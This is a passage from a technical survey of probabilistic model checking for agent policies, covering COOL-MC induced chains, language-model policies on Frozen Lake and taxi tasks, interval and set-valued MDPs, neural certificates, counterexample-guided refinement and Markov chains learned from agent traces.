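4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty, then passes the chain to Storm, which computes the probability.

For the database agent that deletes at once, the tool queries the policy in "start", gets "delete", and adds the states "done" and "lost". Each of these leads only to itself, so the chain is complete with three states and never includes "backed-up". Leaving that state out doesn't change the probability of losing data, because the policy cannot reach it.

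Nobody has checked how the policy behaves in "backed-up". If someone later starts the agent on a database that already has a backup, the result no longer applies, and the engineer has to build a new chain from the new initial state. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) reports a case of this with six small networks that drive a simulated taxi. All six completed two jobs with probability 1. On a version of the task with three jobs, four of them still succeeded with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The two failing networks go wrong only in states that come after the second job, which the two-job check did not visit.

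A network can also pick an action that the MDP does not allow in the current state. According to Gross, COOL-MC then substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. If a network picks "wait" in the state "backed-up", where the only action is to delete, COOL-MC would therefore treat it as choosing to delete. The result holds for the deployed agent only if its software makes the same substitution.

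### Policies that choose at random

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms produce a policy that gives each action a probability. The 2022 version of COOL-MC kept only such a policy's most probable action in each state. This is fast, but it checks a different policy from the one the developers trained. For the database agent that deletes with probability 0.25 and otherwise backs up, this version would ignore the deletions and report a risk of 0.01, when the true risk is 0.0365.

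Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, keep every action that has a positive probability and average the transitions, as the definition of the induced chain requires. They compared this with the older shortcut, and with a check of the whole MDP that ignores the policy, on three simple games:

| Game and question | Most probable action only | Full policy | Highest probability in the whole MDP |
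|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: does the chicken cross the road? | 0.7 (123 states) | 0.7 (496 states) | 1.0 (496 states) |
| Crazy Climber: does the climber ever collide with a falling object? | 0.0 (8,192 states) | 1.0 (40,960 states) | 1.0 (40,960 states) |
| Avoidance: does the agent hit an obstacle in under 100 steps? | 0.84 (625 states) | 0.84 (15,625 states) | 1.0 (15,625 states) |

In Crazy Climber, the shortcut changed the probability of a collision from 1 to 0, probably because the question has no time limit. A policy with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal move at each step has a 63% chance of making one within 1,000 steps, and that probability approaches 1 as the run continues. Checking only the most probable action can miss this risk, because that action may be safe at every step. A question with a step limit, like the one for Avoidance, is less sensitive to rare bad moves and is often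 closer to what an engineer wants to know.

In all three games, the full policy reached as many states as the whole MDP contains, so building the chain step by step didn't reduce the number of states. It was also much slower. For Crazy Climber, Gross and Spieker needed 1,313 seconds, nearly all of it to build the chain, whereas the whole MDP took 0.4 seconds because it needs no network queries. When the whole MDP fits in memory, it therefore seems sensible to compute its maximum risk first, since the queries are unnecessary if that maximum is acceptable.

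### Several agents in one environment

When several agents share an environment, the risk to each depends on what the others do. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) handles agents that take turns by adding a state variable that records whose turn it is. A joint policy wrapper reads this variable, queries the corresponding agent's policy, and returns that agent's action. COOL-MC can treat the wrapper as a single policy on an ordinary MDP, so the construction does not change.

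In one of the test environments, three agents collect coins on a four-by-four grid, and the game ends if two of them collide. The trained agents collided with probability 0.36. This probability depends on all three policies, so retraining any one of them means checking all three together again.

Gross also modelled a simplified Pokémon battle between two agents. For an endgame with 20 hit points and one healing potion left, building the whole MDP ran out of memory at about 31.5 million states. The induced chain, built step by step, had only 6,720 states and took 401 seconds. It showed that the first agent would use its potion with probability 0.65. For a complete battle from 100 hit points, building the whole MDP again ran out of memory, and the induced chain was unfinished after 24 hours.

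Adding agents greatly increases computing time even if the chain stays small. In a gambling task with 100 agents, the chain had only 100 states but took 296 seconds to build, because the time to build each state grew exponentially with the number of agents. Checking the whole MDP ran out of memory at just 24 agents.

### A language model as the policy

In October 2025 Gross and colleagues extended COOL-MC to policies that consist of a language model. A language model reads and writes text, so they placed a translator on either side of it:

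π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

The encoder I turns the state s into a prompt. The language model f generates an answer, and the parser O turns the answer into an action. If the parser finds no valid action, it uses a default action or raises an error. The rest of the construction is unchanged and needs one prompt for every state the policy can reach.

The prompt for Frozen Lake, one of three small tasks, is typical. It describes the icy four-by-four grid, the positions of the holes and the goal, and the effect of each move. It then gives the number of the agent's current cell, and the reply should contain only the name of one action. An intended move succeeds with probability 0.33, and otherwise the agent slides to one side. In the other two tasks, a taxi must not run out of fuel and a trader must not go bankrupt.

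Gross and colleagues tested five open models of roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on one ordinary computer, using fixed random seeds. They also trained a reinforcement-learning policy on each task for comparison. The table gives the probability of the bad outcome, with the number of reachable states and the total time in brackets.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
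|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6 states, 34 s) | 0.98 (17 states, 15,276 s) | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11 states, 13 s) | 0.97 (17 states, 13 s) | 0.15 (691 states, 678 s) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11 states, 7 s) | 0.96 (17 states, 3 s) | 0 (48 states, 10 s) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11 states, 21 s) | 0.96 (17 states, 14 s) | 0 (94 states, 133 s) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11 states, 5 s) | 0 (4 states, 0.5 s) | 0 (48 states, 8 s) |
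| Reinforcement learning | 0 (252 states, 5 s) | 0.18 (14 states, under 1 s) | 0 (130 states, under 1 s) |

Four of the five models almost always drowned on Frozen Lake, so they reached the goal in at most 4% of runs. The reinforcement-learning policy drowned with probability 0.18, which is about as low as possible for a policy that tries to reach the goal. Gross later computed that any policy on this task reaches the goal with probability at most 0.822, and so misses it with probability at least 0.178.

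The taxi results are less informative than they look. Each language model's chain has exactly as many transitions as states, so every state has a single successor and the risk can only be 0 or 1. The reinforcement-learning policy's chain branches, with 507 transitions among 252 states, so the language models never reached the part of the task that involves chance. However, their prompt mentioned only the taxi's position, its fuel and the gas station's location, and gave them no passengers to deliver.

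Another problem with DeepSeek-R1's perfect taxi score is that two of its answers contained no valid action. The chain had only six states, so up to a third of the model's behaviour in it may have come from the parser's default action.

### The policy that never drowned

Mistral's score of 0 on Frozen Lake is the best in that column, better even than the trained policy's. It rests on 4 reachable states and 10 transitions. The prompt describes this grid, where H is a hole, G is the goal and the agent starts in cell 0:

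```
 0    1    2    3
 4    H    6    H
 8    9   10    H
 H   13   14    G
```

Suppose that Mistral always answers "up". In the top row an upward move hits the border and leaves the agent where it is, and a slip takes it one cell to the left or right. The possible next cells are then:

| Current cell | Possible next cells | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
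| 3 | 2, 3 | 2 |

This gives 4 states and 10 transitions, the same as the reported counts. The agent slides back and forth along the top row forever and never reaches the goal.

This is an inference, since Gross and colleagues do not list Mistral's answers, and it assumes that the PRISM model has the same grid as the prompt. If it does, no other explanation fits. In cells 1 and 3, every action except "up" can move the agent directly into a hole. In cell 2, any other action can lead to cell 6, which lies between two holes, and every action there can move the agent into one of them. In cell 0, any action except "up" can lead to cell 4, and working through the cells below shows that no policy is completely safe from there. Gross and colleagues counted no invalid answers from Mistral on this task, so "up" must have been Mistral's own answer and not the parser's default.

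Mistral would have failed any requirement to reach the goal, which is why a safety requirement needs to be paired with one. The stock-market column has the same weakness. Gemma 3n and Mistral both have a bankruptcy risk of 0, with 48 states and 140 transitions, so they may well have behaved identically. A trader that only holds cash cannot go bankrupt, and the table doesn't show whether either model made any money.

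### What the queries cost

Llama 3.2 took 678 seconds for the 691 states of the stock-market task, or about one second per state. At that rate, a chain with a million reachable states would take about 12 days. Little of that time would go to the model checker, which can often solve a chain of that size in seconds.

The time per state varies widely between models. Mistral needed about 0.17 seconds per state on the stock-market task, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, needed about 15 minutes per state on Frozen Lake. At that speed, the 691-state chain would have taken about a week, and a million states would take about 28 years. DeepSeek-R1 was the smallest model in the study but by far the slowest to check, and other models that reason at length would presumably be slow too.

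Querying many states at once shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. The tool could reduce the computation by storing answers and reusing them whenever two states produce the same prompt. The taxi prompt contains only two coordinates and a fuel level, so all states that differ only in their passengers could share one answer.

### What a fixed seed leaves out

The result of such a check depends on the language model, the prompt, the parser and the seed. Developers normally let a language model sample its answers at random, in which case no single seed describes what the deployed agent does.

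Suppose a language model in the "start" state of the database example outputs "back up" 75% of the time and "delete" 25% of the time. With a fixed seed, it gives the same answer on every visit. The check therefore reports a risk of 0.01 for about three-quarters of seeds and 0.1 for the rest, but never the sampled agent's true risk of 0.0365. Averaging over many seeds gives only 0.0325, because the sampled agent draws a new answer each time a failed backup returns it to "start".

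The method for stochastic policies would solve this if the tool had the probability of each action. Gross and colleagues could not obtain these probabilities because Ollama, the software that ran their models, did not provide probabilities for the next token (the word or piece of a word that the model adds at each step). An engineer could instead estimate the action probabilities by sampling each prompt many times, but this requires many more queries and makes the result statistical rather than exact.

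Developers can make a model always pick its most likely next token by setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 0. Gross points out that cloud services may still answer differently from one call to the next. A chain built from a model hosted on a company's servers may therefore differ from one built a day later from the same prompts.

Model checking can be applied to text generation itself when token probabilities are available. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool for this called LLMchecker. Each state of its Markov chain is a piece of text, and each transition adds one token. At each step, the tool selects tokens from most to least likely until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold or their number reaches a cap. It assigns the remaining probability to a dead-end state.

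In one test, Mistral-7B continued the words "The player won because" for five tokens. The tool kept at most 15 tokens per step, aiming to cover 80% of the probability. The chain had 255,085 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check, and the text leaned towards male terms with probability 0.0365. This figure is a lower bound because it excludes any text that passes through a dead end. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, the chain covers 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the total probability of five-token continuations. An agent's replies are often hundreds of tokens long, so the approach is far from covering a real agent.

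### Newer language models

In their October 2025 study, Gross and colleagues aimed to show that the check is feasible. They did not tune their prompts, and the models they tested were far weaker than the best of 2026, so the scores are poor evidence of how a current model would do on the same tasks. No one seems to have repeated the state-by-state check on 2026 models. In their August 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues also found no study within its scope that applied PRISM-style PCTL checking to the plans of language-model agents.

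The nearest direct evidence comes from a 2026 study in which Gross and Spieker asked newer language models questions about seven MDPs, including Frozen Lake and a stock market, and graded the answers against exact values from Storm. On a set of Frozen Lake states chosen to be difficult, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 31B each named an optimal action 55% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. Gross and Spieker caution that a model that does well on such questions may still fail to reach the goal when it acts as the policy.

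The share of states in which a policy picks an optimal action can't replace a check of the induced chain, as the taxi networks of Gross show. Two of the networks picked an optimal action in only 39% of states but still completed both jobs with probability 1, because the states they got wrong did not affect the outcome. Another network was optimal in 98.4% of states for a stricter requirement, under which the taxi must never carry a passenger with fewer than four units of fuel. It met that requirement with probability 0, because the taxi was certain to reach states where the network chose wrongly.

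That work also suggests a way to make fewer queries. Gross had two large 2026 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write all the weights of a small neural network. This works because a network can express simple rules exactly. For example, for a whole-number input f and a threshold c, max(0, f − c + 1) − max(0, f − c) equals 1 if f is at least c and 0 otherwise, so two artificial neurons can test a condition such as "fuel is at least 4". COOL-MC then checked the finished network. Each run needed only a few calls to the language model, however many states the network could reach, and the network does not change afterwards, so anyone can reproduce the result.

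All 18 runs on Frozen Lake, the two-job taxi and the stock market reached the best possible probability at the first attempt. Language models have probably improved at Frozen Lake since the 2025 results, but the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison. The newer models received the full PRISM code and could plan a whole policy in advance, whereas the older ones had to name a single move from a short description. Gross also cannot rule out that the newer models saw these public benchmarks during training.

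*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write lists of rules instead of weights. For example, one rule permits any move that avoids walls, brings the agent closer to its next goal and cannot slip into the path of a moving obstacle. PRISM checks the list on each new map before the agent uses it, and accepts the list only if the less favourable of the two bounds it computes meets every requirement.

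The first lists that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote, without feedback, passed on 76% of unfamiliar random maps. With feedback from the model checker and automatic repairs, the figure rose to 91%. Both figures are averages over maps, but the check also identifies the maps on which a list fails, so an engineer doesn't have to rely on an average. The check took a median of 2.7 seconds per list and map, compared with 808 seconds to produce a new list.

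A written controller can also make exact checking possible when the full model is too large to build. For a simplified Pac-Man game of 100 steps, Arya and colleagues could not build the whole MDP, but they could build and check the part that their rules allow, which had 14.1 million states. They found that the rules failed the requirement. Querying a language model for an action in each of those states, at one query per second, would have taken 163 days.

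## Proven bounds when there are too many states to list

A car's position and speed can take any value within a range, so a model of a car has infinitely many states. A tool that queries the policy state by state would never finish. An engineer can instead group similar states and compute with the groups. This smaller model, called an abstraction, gives a bound on the risk rather than its exact value. Whether the bound is proven depends on what the engineer assumes about the states in each group.

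### Merging two states

Suppose the database agent receives one of two databases to delete. Deleting the first loses data with probability 0.02, and deleting the second does so with probability 0.08. To reduce the number of states by one, the engineer merges the two starting states and must assign the merged state a risk.

A sound abstraction reports the range from 0.02 to 0.08, not the average of 0.05. Using the average would let the agent pass a limit of 0.06, even though it exceeds that limit whenever it receives the second database. The upper end of the range is a true bound for both databases, though it is four times the first database's value.

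The same mistake is easy to make with continuous states. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a common construction in which the engineer divides the state space into cells, picks one representative point in each and computes the transition probabilities from that point. Other points in the cell may be more dangerous, so the result is a proof only if it includes a bound on the error from using one point per cell.

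*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) defines soundness so that the model includes the error. For any real state in a region and any action, the probabilities of landing in each region next must be among those the abstraction allows for the whole region. The labels must also be cautious, so a region that contains even one unsafe state counts as unsafe.

The bound holds because the checker computes the worst behaviour that the abstraction allows, and the real behaviour is among those allowed. *DARSY* (2026), which presents a tool for building such models, treats the uncertain part of the abstraction as an adversary that can mimic the real system. A run that leaves the area covered by the model counts as a failure, so the bound still holds.

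### Interval MDPs

An interval MDP gives each transition probability as a range instead of a single number. It therefore represents infinitely many ordinary MDPs, one for each way of picking numbers from the ranges so that the probabilities for each action add up to 1.

Suppose deleting can now also fail, which returns the agent to "start", and the merged state has these ranges. The last column gives the checker's current estimate of the risk from each next state.

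| Next state | Range of its probability | Estimated risk from there |
|---|---|---|
| lost | 0.02 to 0.08 | 1 |
| start | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |
| done | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0 |

To find the worst case, the checker first gives every next state its lowest probability. These add up to 0.72, and the checker assigns as much of the remaining 0.28 as possible to the most dangerous state, then to the next most dangerous, and so on. "Lost" gets 0.06 and reaches its limit of 0.08, "start" gets 0.2 and reaches 0.3, and "done" gets the last 0.02. The worst average is then 0.08 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.1 + 0.62 · 0 = 0.11. Assigning the 0.28 in the opposite order gives the best case, 0.03.

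This is one step of robust value iteration, which is ordinary value iteration plus the search over the ranges. If deleting is the only action, the next pass gives 0.113, and the values approach 0.08 / 0.7, or about 0.114.

*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) proves that when an engineer transfers a policy from its interval MDP to the real system, the policy's probability of meeting the requirement lies between the model's minimum and maximum. The maximum is useful too, but papers on controllers mostly report the minimum, which is the guaranteed probability of success. Like an upper bound on risk, this is a worst-case guarantee, but it also counts runs that never reach the goal as failures.

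### Bounding what a neural network will do

A neural policy adds a difficulty, because the probabilities with which it picks its actions can differ widely within one region. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to put ranges on them. In their model the environment's response to each action is certain, so the only randomness is in the policy's choice. The method has five steps:

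1. Cover the starting states with regions, which are rectangles, octagons or more general shapes with flat sides.
2. For each region, compute the lowest and highest probability with which the network picks each action there.
3. If any of these ranges is wider than a chosen threshold, cut the region in two and go back to step 2 for each half.
4. For each action, compute a new region that is certain to contain every state the action can lead to. Repeat from step 2 for the new regions until the time limit, which is a fixed number of moves.
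5. Solve the resulting interval MDP for the highest probability of reaching an unsafe region.

Step 4 is a case of abstract interpretation, which means computing with whole sets of states and always rounding outwards.

Step 2 uses mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a quantity under linear conditions when some variables must be whole numbers. The method suits Bacci and Parker's networks because each hidden neuron either outputs 0 or passes its input on unchanged. A variable with the value 0 or 1 represents which it does, and everything else in the network is linear. The solver finds the highest and lowest score the network can give each action in the region, so three actions take six optimisations. With 128 hidden neurons, each optimisation could in principle involve 2¹²⁸ on-off patterns, but solvers can rule out most of them.

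The network's last step turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Suppose the score for braking lies between 1 and 2 in some region, and the score for accelerating between 0 and 0.5. Braking is most probable when the scores are 2 and 0, which gives e² / (e² + e⁰), or 0.88. It is least probable when they are 1 and 0.5, which gives 0.62. The range from 0.62 to 0.88 covers every state in the region, but it may be too wide, because the two extreme scores might belong to different states.

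To decide where to cut a region, the program queries the network at 1,000 random points in it and looks for the line that best separates high probabilities from low ones. The sampling doesn't weaken the proof, because it affects only the choice of cut, and the program accepts a region as finished only after the exact optimisation has confirmed its ranges.

Bacci and Parker prove that the result is at least the true probability of failure from every state in the starting region, but they do not claim a matching lower bound. One obstacle is the cautious labelling, since an agent that enters an "unsafe" region may be in a safe part of it.

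### What the bounds were worth

Bacci and Parker tested the method on three small control problems: keeping a ball bouncing with a paddle, keeping a car from running into the one ahead, and keeping a pole near upright. Each network had two hidden layers, with 32 neurons each for the ball and 64 each for the other problems. The table shows some of the results. "Reuse" means that when a new region lies inside an earlier one, the program uses the earlier one instead to keep the model small.

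| Problem | Moves | Regions used | Size of interval MDP | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, narrow range of starts | 20 | rectangles, reuse | 411 | 0 | 1 |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | rectangles, reuse | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | rectangles, no reuse | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | octagons, reuse | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
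| Car, threshold 0.5 | 7 | rectangles, reuse | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Car, threshold 0.33 | 7 | octagons, no reuse | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pole, threshold 0.5 | 6 | rectangles, reuse | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

The three rows for the ball with a wide range of starts concern the same network and the same question. The octagons prove that the network's true risk is 0, so the bound of 0.63 from the first attempt with rectangles came entirely from the abstraction. A high bound therefore shows only that one attempt failed to prove an agent safe, not that the agent is dangerous.

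The shape of the regions mattered as much as their number. Octagons reduced the bound to 0 with fewer regions than the rectangles needed to reach 0.63. However, more flexible shapes did not always help. For the car, with a threshold of 0.33 and reuse, octagons gave a bound of 0.078, while shapes fitted to the network's decision boundaries gave 0.47. Bacci and Parker suspect that the fitted shapes covered such large areas that they overlapped the unsafe region.

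The time limits are short. Most are the longest that the program could handle within three hours, and the bound for the pole covers only six moves. The car can start 3 metres behind another car and 4 metres per second faster than it. Even braking at the maximum of 1 metre per second squared, it would hit the other car after about 0.84 seconds. If the car's seven-move bound of 0.031 covers this start, the seven moves together last less than 0.84 seconds.

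### When the bounds are too loose to use

These methods can produce bounds that are correct but too loose to be useful. For example, Gracia and Lahijanian computed controllers for a simulated three-dimensional unicycle that had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. With an interval MDP of 27,001 regions, the controller succeeded in about 87% of simulated runs, but the guaranteed probability of success averaged only 4.8%.

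The bounds are loose partly because an interval MDP limits the probability of each destination separately. Gracia and Lahijanian give an example with six regions in a row and random noise that falls into one of five equally likely bands. From the first region, noise in band 1 moves the system to region 1 or 2, band 2 moves it to region 2 or 3, and so on up to band 5, which moves it to region 5 or 6. The interval MDP therefore allows regions 4 and 5 a probability of up to 0.4 each and region 6 up to 0.2. If these three regions were unsafe, the worst case would put all the probability there, giving a risk of 1. But bands 1 and 2 can never lead to region 4 or beyond, so the risk of one step is at most 0.6.

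Their solution is a set-valued MDP, which fixes the probability of each noise band at 0.2 and lets the adversary choose only among the regions that band can reach. This gives 0.6 in the example. They prove that its bounds are never looser than those of an interval MDP with the same division of states and noise.

The other remedy is a finer division. The next table shows the effect of both remedies on a two-dimensional unicycle, which succeeded in more than 99% of simulated runs in every case. The times, in minutes, cover building and solving the model.

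| Regions | Interval MDP: guaranteed success | Minutes | Set-valued MDP: guaranteed success | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 901 | 0.645 | 0.9 | 0.923 | 0.8 |
| 2,026 | 0.956 | 2.8 | 0.971 | 1.8 |
| 3,601 | 0.942 | 9.1 | 0.978 | 3.0 |
| 5,626 | 0.957 | 19.3 | 0.984 | 5.1 |

The first refinement of the interval MDP roughly doubled the number of regions and raised the guarantee from 0.645 to 0.956. The next two increased the time from 2.8 to 19.3 minutes but added almost nothing to the guarantee. One likely reason is that the noise stayed divided into the same 145 pieces, so dividing the states more finely could not remove the error that came from the noise. The small fall in the guarantee at 3,601 regions probably reflects the random choice of 100 starting regions for each average.

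For the three-dimensional unicycle, Gracia and Lahijanian instead divided the noise more finely, into 101 pieces rather than 37. This raised the interval MDP's guarantee from 0.048 to 0.479, and the time from about 7 to 13 minutes. With the set-valued MDP, the guarantee rose from 0.411 to 0.707, and the time from 12 to 28 minutes. Even the higher guarantee is still some way below the 91% success rate in simulation.

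Refinement tightens a bound when it separates states that behave differently, and otherwise mostly adds computation. Bounds can also be loose because estimates of where a system can go are too generous. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that such estimates may add transitions that never appear in the sampled data. The probability ranges for these transitions start at 0, which leaves open whether the transitions are possible.

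### Splitting only where a violation is false

Bacci and Parker's program splits a region whenever the network's action probabilities vary too much there, even if the region is far from any unsafe state. Counterexample-guided refinement instead splits regions according to the requirement being checked. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, extended this idea from ordinary model checking to MDPs. Their merged states keep all the transitions of the original states as separate choices.

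Suppose the agent must now clear both databases, first the one with a risk of 0.02 and then the one with a risk of 0.08. The probability of losing any data must be at most 0.1. The true risk is 0.02 + 0.98 · 0.08 = 0.0984, just within the limit. The engineer starts with a coarse model that merges "first database" and "second database" into a single state.

After successfully deleting the first database, the agent moves to the second, which now belongs to the same merged state. In the small model, the agent can therefore delete the first database repeatedly, with a 2% chance of losing data each time. The maximum risk x satisfies x = max{0.02 + 0.98x, 0.08}, and the least solution is 1, so the requirement fails in the small model.

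The program then extracts a counterexample from the merged model and tests whether the original model can reproduce it. The counterexample is the loop of repeated deletions, which exceeds the 0.1 limit after six rounds. The original model cannot complete even two rounds, because the second deletion always concerns the other database. The counterexample is therefore spurious, so the program splits the merged state and checks again. The new model gives 0.0984, and the agent passes. If the limit had been 0.09, the second check would have produced a counterexample that the original model can reproduce, and the agent would have correctly failed.

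For a finite MDP this process must end, since enough splits reproduce the original model. It saves work only if it produces an answer well before then.

Counterexamples are harder to handle than in ordinary model checking. Chadha and Viswanathan show that sets of runs, tree-shaped models and plain Markov chains each fail to explain some violations of the safety requirements they consider, so they use small MDPs as counterexamples instead. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. But a counterexample from which nothing can be removed is good enough, and their algorithm finds one in polynomial time.

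### Certificates in place of regions

An engineer can also verify a neural policy without building a finite model. The certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues list one value for each state of a finite MDP. With continuous states, the certificate is a function that assigns a number of at least 0 to every state. If the number starts at 1, never rises on average from one step to the next, and is at least a million in every unsafe state, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most one in a million. A proof that the agent also reaches its goal requires the number to fall by some minimum amount on average at each step until the agent gets there.

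Such functions are hard to find by hand. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the state of the art as a search that uses a neural network as the certificate. One program trains the network, and another looks for states where the network violates a condition. These counterexamples guide the next round of training.

The checking program relies on a limit on how steeply the certificate can change between neighbouring states, and a certificate that climbs from 1 to a million is very steep. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, therefore use logarithms, which turn a million into about 14. They verified neural policies that reach their goal safely with probabilities as high as 99.9999%. These guarantees are far stronger than the bounds from Bacci and Parker's interval MDPs, but the two groups solved different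 tasks, so the figures do not show which method is better. A certificate also proves only the requirement it was made for, whereas an engineer can check several requirements on the same interval MDP.

### How large the systems can be

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. Gracia and Lahijanian also checked a fixed controller that regulates the temperature of several rooms, dividing each room's temperature range into 12 parts. Two rooms gave 145 regions, three gave 1,729 and four gave 20,737, including one region for all unsafe states. Solving the interval MDP took 0.05 seconds for two rooms, about 1.6 seconds for three and 67 seconds for four. At the same resolution, ten rooms would need about 62 billion regions.

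Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, reduce the memory needed to store transitions. If independent noise acts on each quantity, the model can store a separate set of probability ranges for each quantity instead of a range for every combination. Four quantities divided into ten parts each then need 40 ranges for each region and action instead of 10,000, though the number of regions stays the same. On five systems, the largest a four-dimensional robot, their method used up to 23 times less memory than an ordinary interval MDP and raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points. They estimate the ranges from recorded transitions, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence.

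These sizes are tiny compared with most modern agents. The finite models of Gracia and Lahijanian and of Nazeri and colleagues cover systems with two to four dimensions, and neither study verified a neural policy. Bacci and Parker verified neural policies, but with at most 128 hidden neurons and at most 20 moves. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call scalability the dominant bottleneck for multi-step checks. They also find no standard benchmarks for such checks, which makes progress hard to measure.

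Tools that bound a network's output for a single decision are more mature. In the survey's comparison, programs that push approximate bounds through the network layer by layer scaled better than exact solvers. Building the abstraction took most of the run time in Bacci and Parker's work, so replacing their exact optimisation with such a program might allow larger networks. But the approximate bounds would be looser and would probably force more cuts, and the number of cuts grows exponentially in the worst case.

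Faster solvers would not be enough for language models, which are Transformers. Marzari and colleagues list Transformers as an open problem for two reasons. Attention layers are not made of linear pieces, so an encoding with one on-off variable per neuron no longer describes them exactly. Transformers also base each decision on a history of varying length, which does not fit naturally into a fixed set of regions in a low-dimensional space.

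## Models learned from records of what agents did

An engineer who wants to verify an agent that answers email or repairs software usually has neither a transition table nor equations of motion to start from. But the engineer can run the agent and record a trace of each run, which lists the states the agent passed through and the actions it took. With enough traces, the engineer can estimate the transition probabilities by counting transitions.

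A model learned from records of an agent's runs is a statistical estimate, so it can't prove anything about the agent. Its error depends on the number of runs and on how well the states were chosen.

### From a log to a transition table

The work usually takes five steps:

1. Run the agent many times and log every step.
2. Choose a small set of states and assign each logged step to one of them.
3. Count how often each state follows each other state, and turn the counts into probabilities.
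4. Adjust the probabilities to allow for transitions that are possible but missing from the log.
5. Test the model on runs that played no part in building it, then pass it to a model checker.

Wang and colleagues' household robot, which must not leave a lit stove unattended for too long, illustrates the third step. One of its states is "stove off, robot in the kitchen". Of the 184 transitions out of that state, 31 lead to the state in which the stove is on, so the estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or 16.85%.

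That is a probability per step, and the length of a step depends on how the engineer logs the agent. Wang and colleagues record one state for each action of the household robot. For a self-driving car, they record one in every control cycle, which lasts a tenth of a second. Very little changes in that time, so the car stays in the same state from one step to the next with a probability above 99.9%.

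A log records only the actions the agent chose, so plain counting produces a Markov chain that estimates the agent's induced chain. This chain combines the agent's habits with the behaviour of its surroundings and the tasks people gave it, so the 16.85% would rise if the robot had to cook more often. By default, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues draws the agent's inputs uniformly at random, but an engineer who knows how often each kind of task occurs can sample accordingly. Changing the prompt or the language model also requires new traces.

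### Who decides what counts as a state

Five recent tools choose their states in different ways. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) leaves the choice of states to the developer. ProbGuard (Wang and colleagues) takes them from the safety rule. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) learns them from the log with a decision tree. TraceToChain, presented in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026), clusters similar steps. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort the steps into categories.

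| Tool | Type of model | Traces in the study |
|---|---|---|
| AgentGuard | MDP | proof of concept on a program-repair agent |
| ProbGuard | Markov chain | 30 runs for each household task or driving scenario |
| TriCEGAR | MDP | 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 anomalous sequences of file operations |
| TraceToChain | Markov chain | 400 synthetic runs for each of seven agent designs |
| ATLAS | Markov chain | 20 runs on each of 12 test machines |

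Choosing states by hand is easiest when the agent already works in stages. Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that uses 14 tools to fix bugs. Its control program moves it between stages such as understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix, and AgentGuard can use these stages as states. Many agents have no such stages. A hand-made list of states also has to be rewritten whenever the agent changes, which is one reason Koohestani and colleagues later automated the choice.

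Taking the states from the safety rule limits the model to facts relevant to the danger. For the stove rule, Wang and colleagues use three yes-or-no questions, which give at most eight states: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for at least the permitted time. The code for this step was about 200 lines of Python for household tasks and 250 for driving.

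The third question has a weakness, because its answer changes only once the limit has passed. Until then, the model assigns the same probability to the robot breaking the rule at the next step, however long the robot has been away. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in their traffic rules, one of which requires a car to start moving within ten seconds of a green light if nothing is in its way. They turn the rule into an automaton that counts down 100 control cycles, then combine it with the learned chain using the product construction that model checkers use for rules about history. The same countdown would fix the stove model but would add more states.

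TriCEGAR starts with all the logged snapshots of an agent's variables in one group. It then tries many yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has written any files yet, and keeps the one that best predicts which tool the agent uses next. Each answer forms a new group, which the program splits again until no question helps enough. The groups that remain are the states. The measure of how much a question helps is its information gain:

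gain = H(before) − weighted average of H(after), where H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of snapshots followed by a given tool. If four snapshots come before a read and four before a write, H is 1 bit. The information gain is 1 bit for a question that separates the two groups perfectly, but only 0.19 bits for one that puts three reads and one write on one side and one read and three writes on the other.

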